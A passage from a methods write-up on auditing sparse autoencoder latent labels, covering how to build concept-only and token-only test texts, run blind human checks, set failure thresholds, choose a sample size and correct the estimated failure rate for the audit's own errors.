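4. For each latent, write 20 natural texts that contain those tokens without the concept, and 20 that express the concept without the tokens. For a token-in-context label, the context takes the place of the concept. For a token label, use the theme that its examples share, which tests whether the label is too literal.
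5. Have people check the texts without knowing which ones activated the latent.
6. Record the activation on every token, and report the firing rate for each kind of text separately.

The human checks in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* are a good model for the fifth step because they include controls that show whether raters can do the task. Besides the generated texts, raters judged 24 real activating examples and 16 texts written for unrelated latents. They rated 96% of the real examples as closely related or indistinguishable, and all 16 unrelated texts as weakly related or unrelated.

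The auditors should decide in advance what counts as failure. One reasonable rule is that a concept label fails if the latent fires on fewer than half of the texts with only the concept, or on more than half of those with only the token. Twenty texts are enough unless the true rate is close to half. A latent that fires on 70% of all concept-only texts would fire on fewer than half of a sample of 20 only about 2% of the time.

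Separate rates are useful because a label that is merely too broad, such as "web development" for the Dart latent, would also fail on most concept-only texts. A latent that tracks the word "forever" but is labeled "eternal states" should also fire on texts that use the word for something trivial, such as a queue that took forever.

### How many latents to test

If the true rate is $p$, the number of latents needed for a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence is

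$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a rate near 40% and a margin of five points, this gives $3.84 \times 0.24 / 0.0025 \approx 369$, so about 370 latents would be enough. If the true rate were 10%, the same sample would have a margin of about three points.

This sample size is for estimating the rate among all latents. To estimate the failure rate among concept labels equally well, the auditors would need 370 concept labels, or about 555 latents if two-thirds of labels name a concept. They would need an even larger sample to compare layers, because splitting 370 latents evenly over five layers leaves 74 in each, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

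The workload is manageable. Building the reference set for *DECODE* took about eight hours for 233 latents, or two minutes each, so sorting 555 labels at that speed would take about 19 hours per person. Checking all 22,200 test texts would take longer, but a language model could write them and people could check a random sample.

A larger sample would not correct mistakes in the test itself. Suppose the audit catches 90% of overstated labels but also wrongly fails 10% of good ones. The expected result is then

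$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)$$

A true rate of 40% would come out as 42%, a small error, but a true rate of 5% would come out as 14%. The auditors could measure how often they make each kind of mistake by including latents whose behavior is already well established, some with accurate labels and some with deliberately overstated ones, and then correct the estimated rate.
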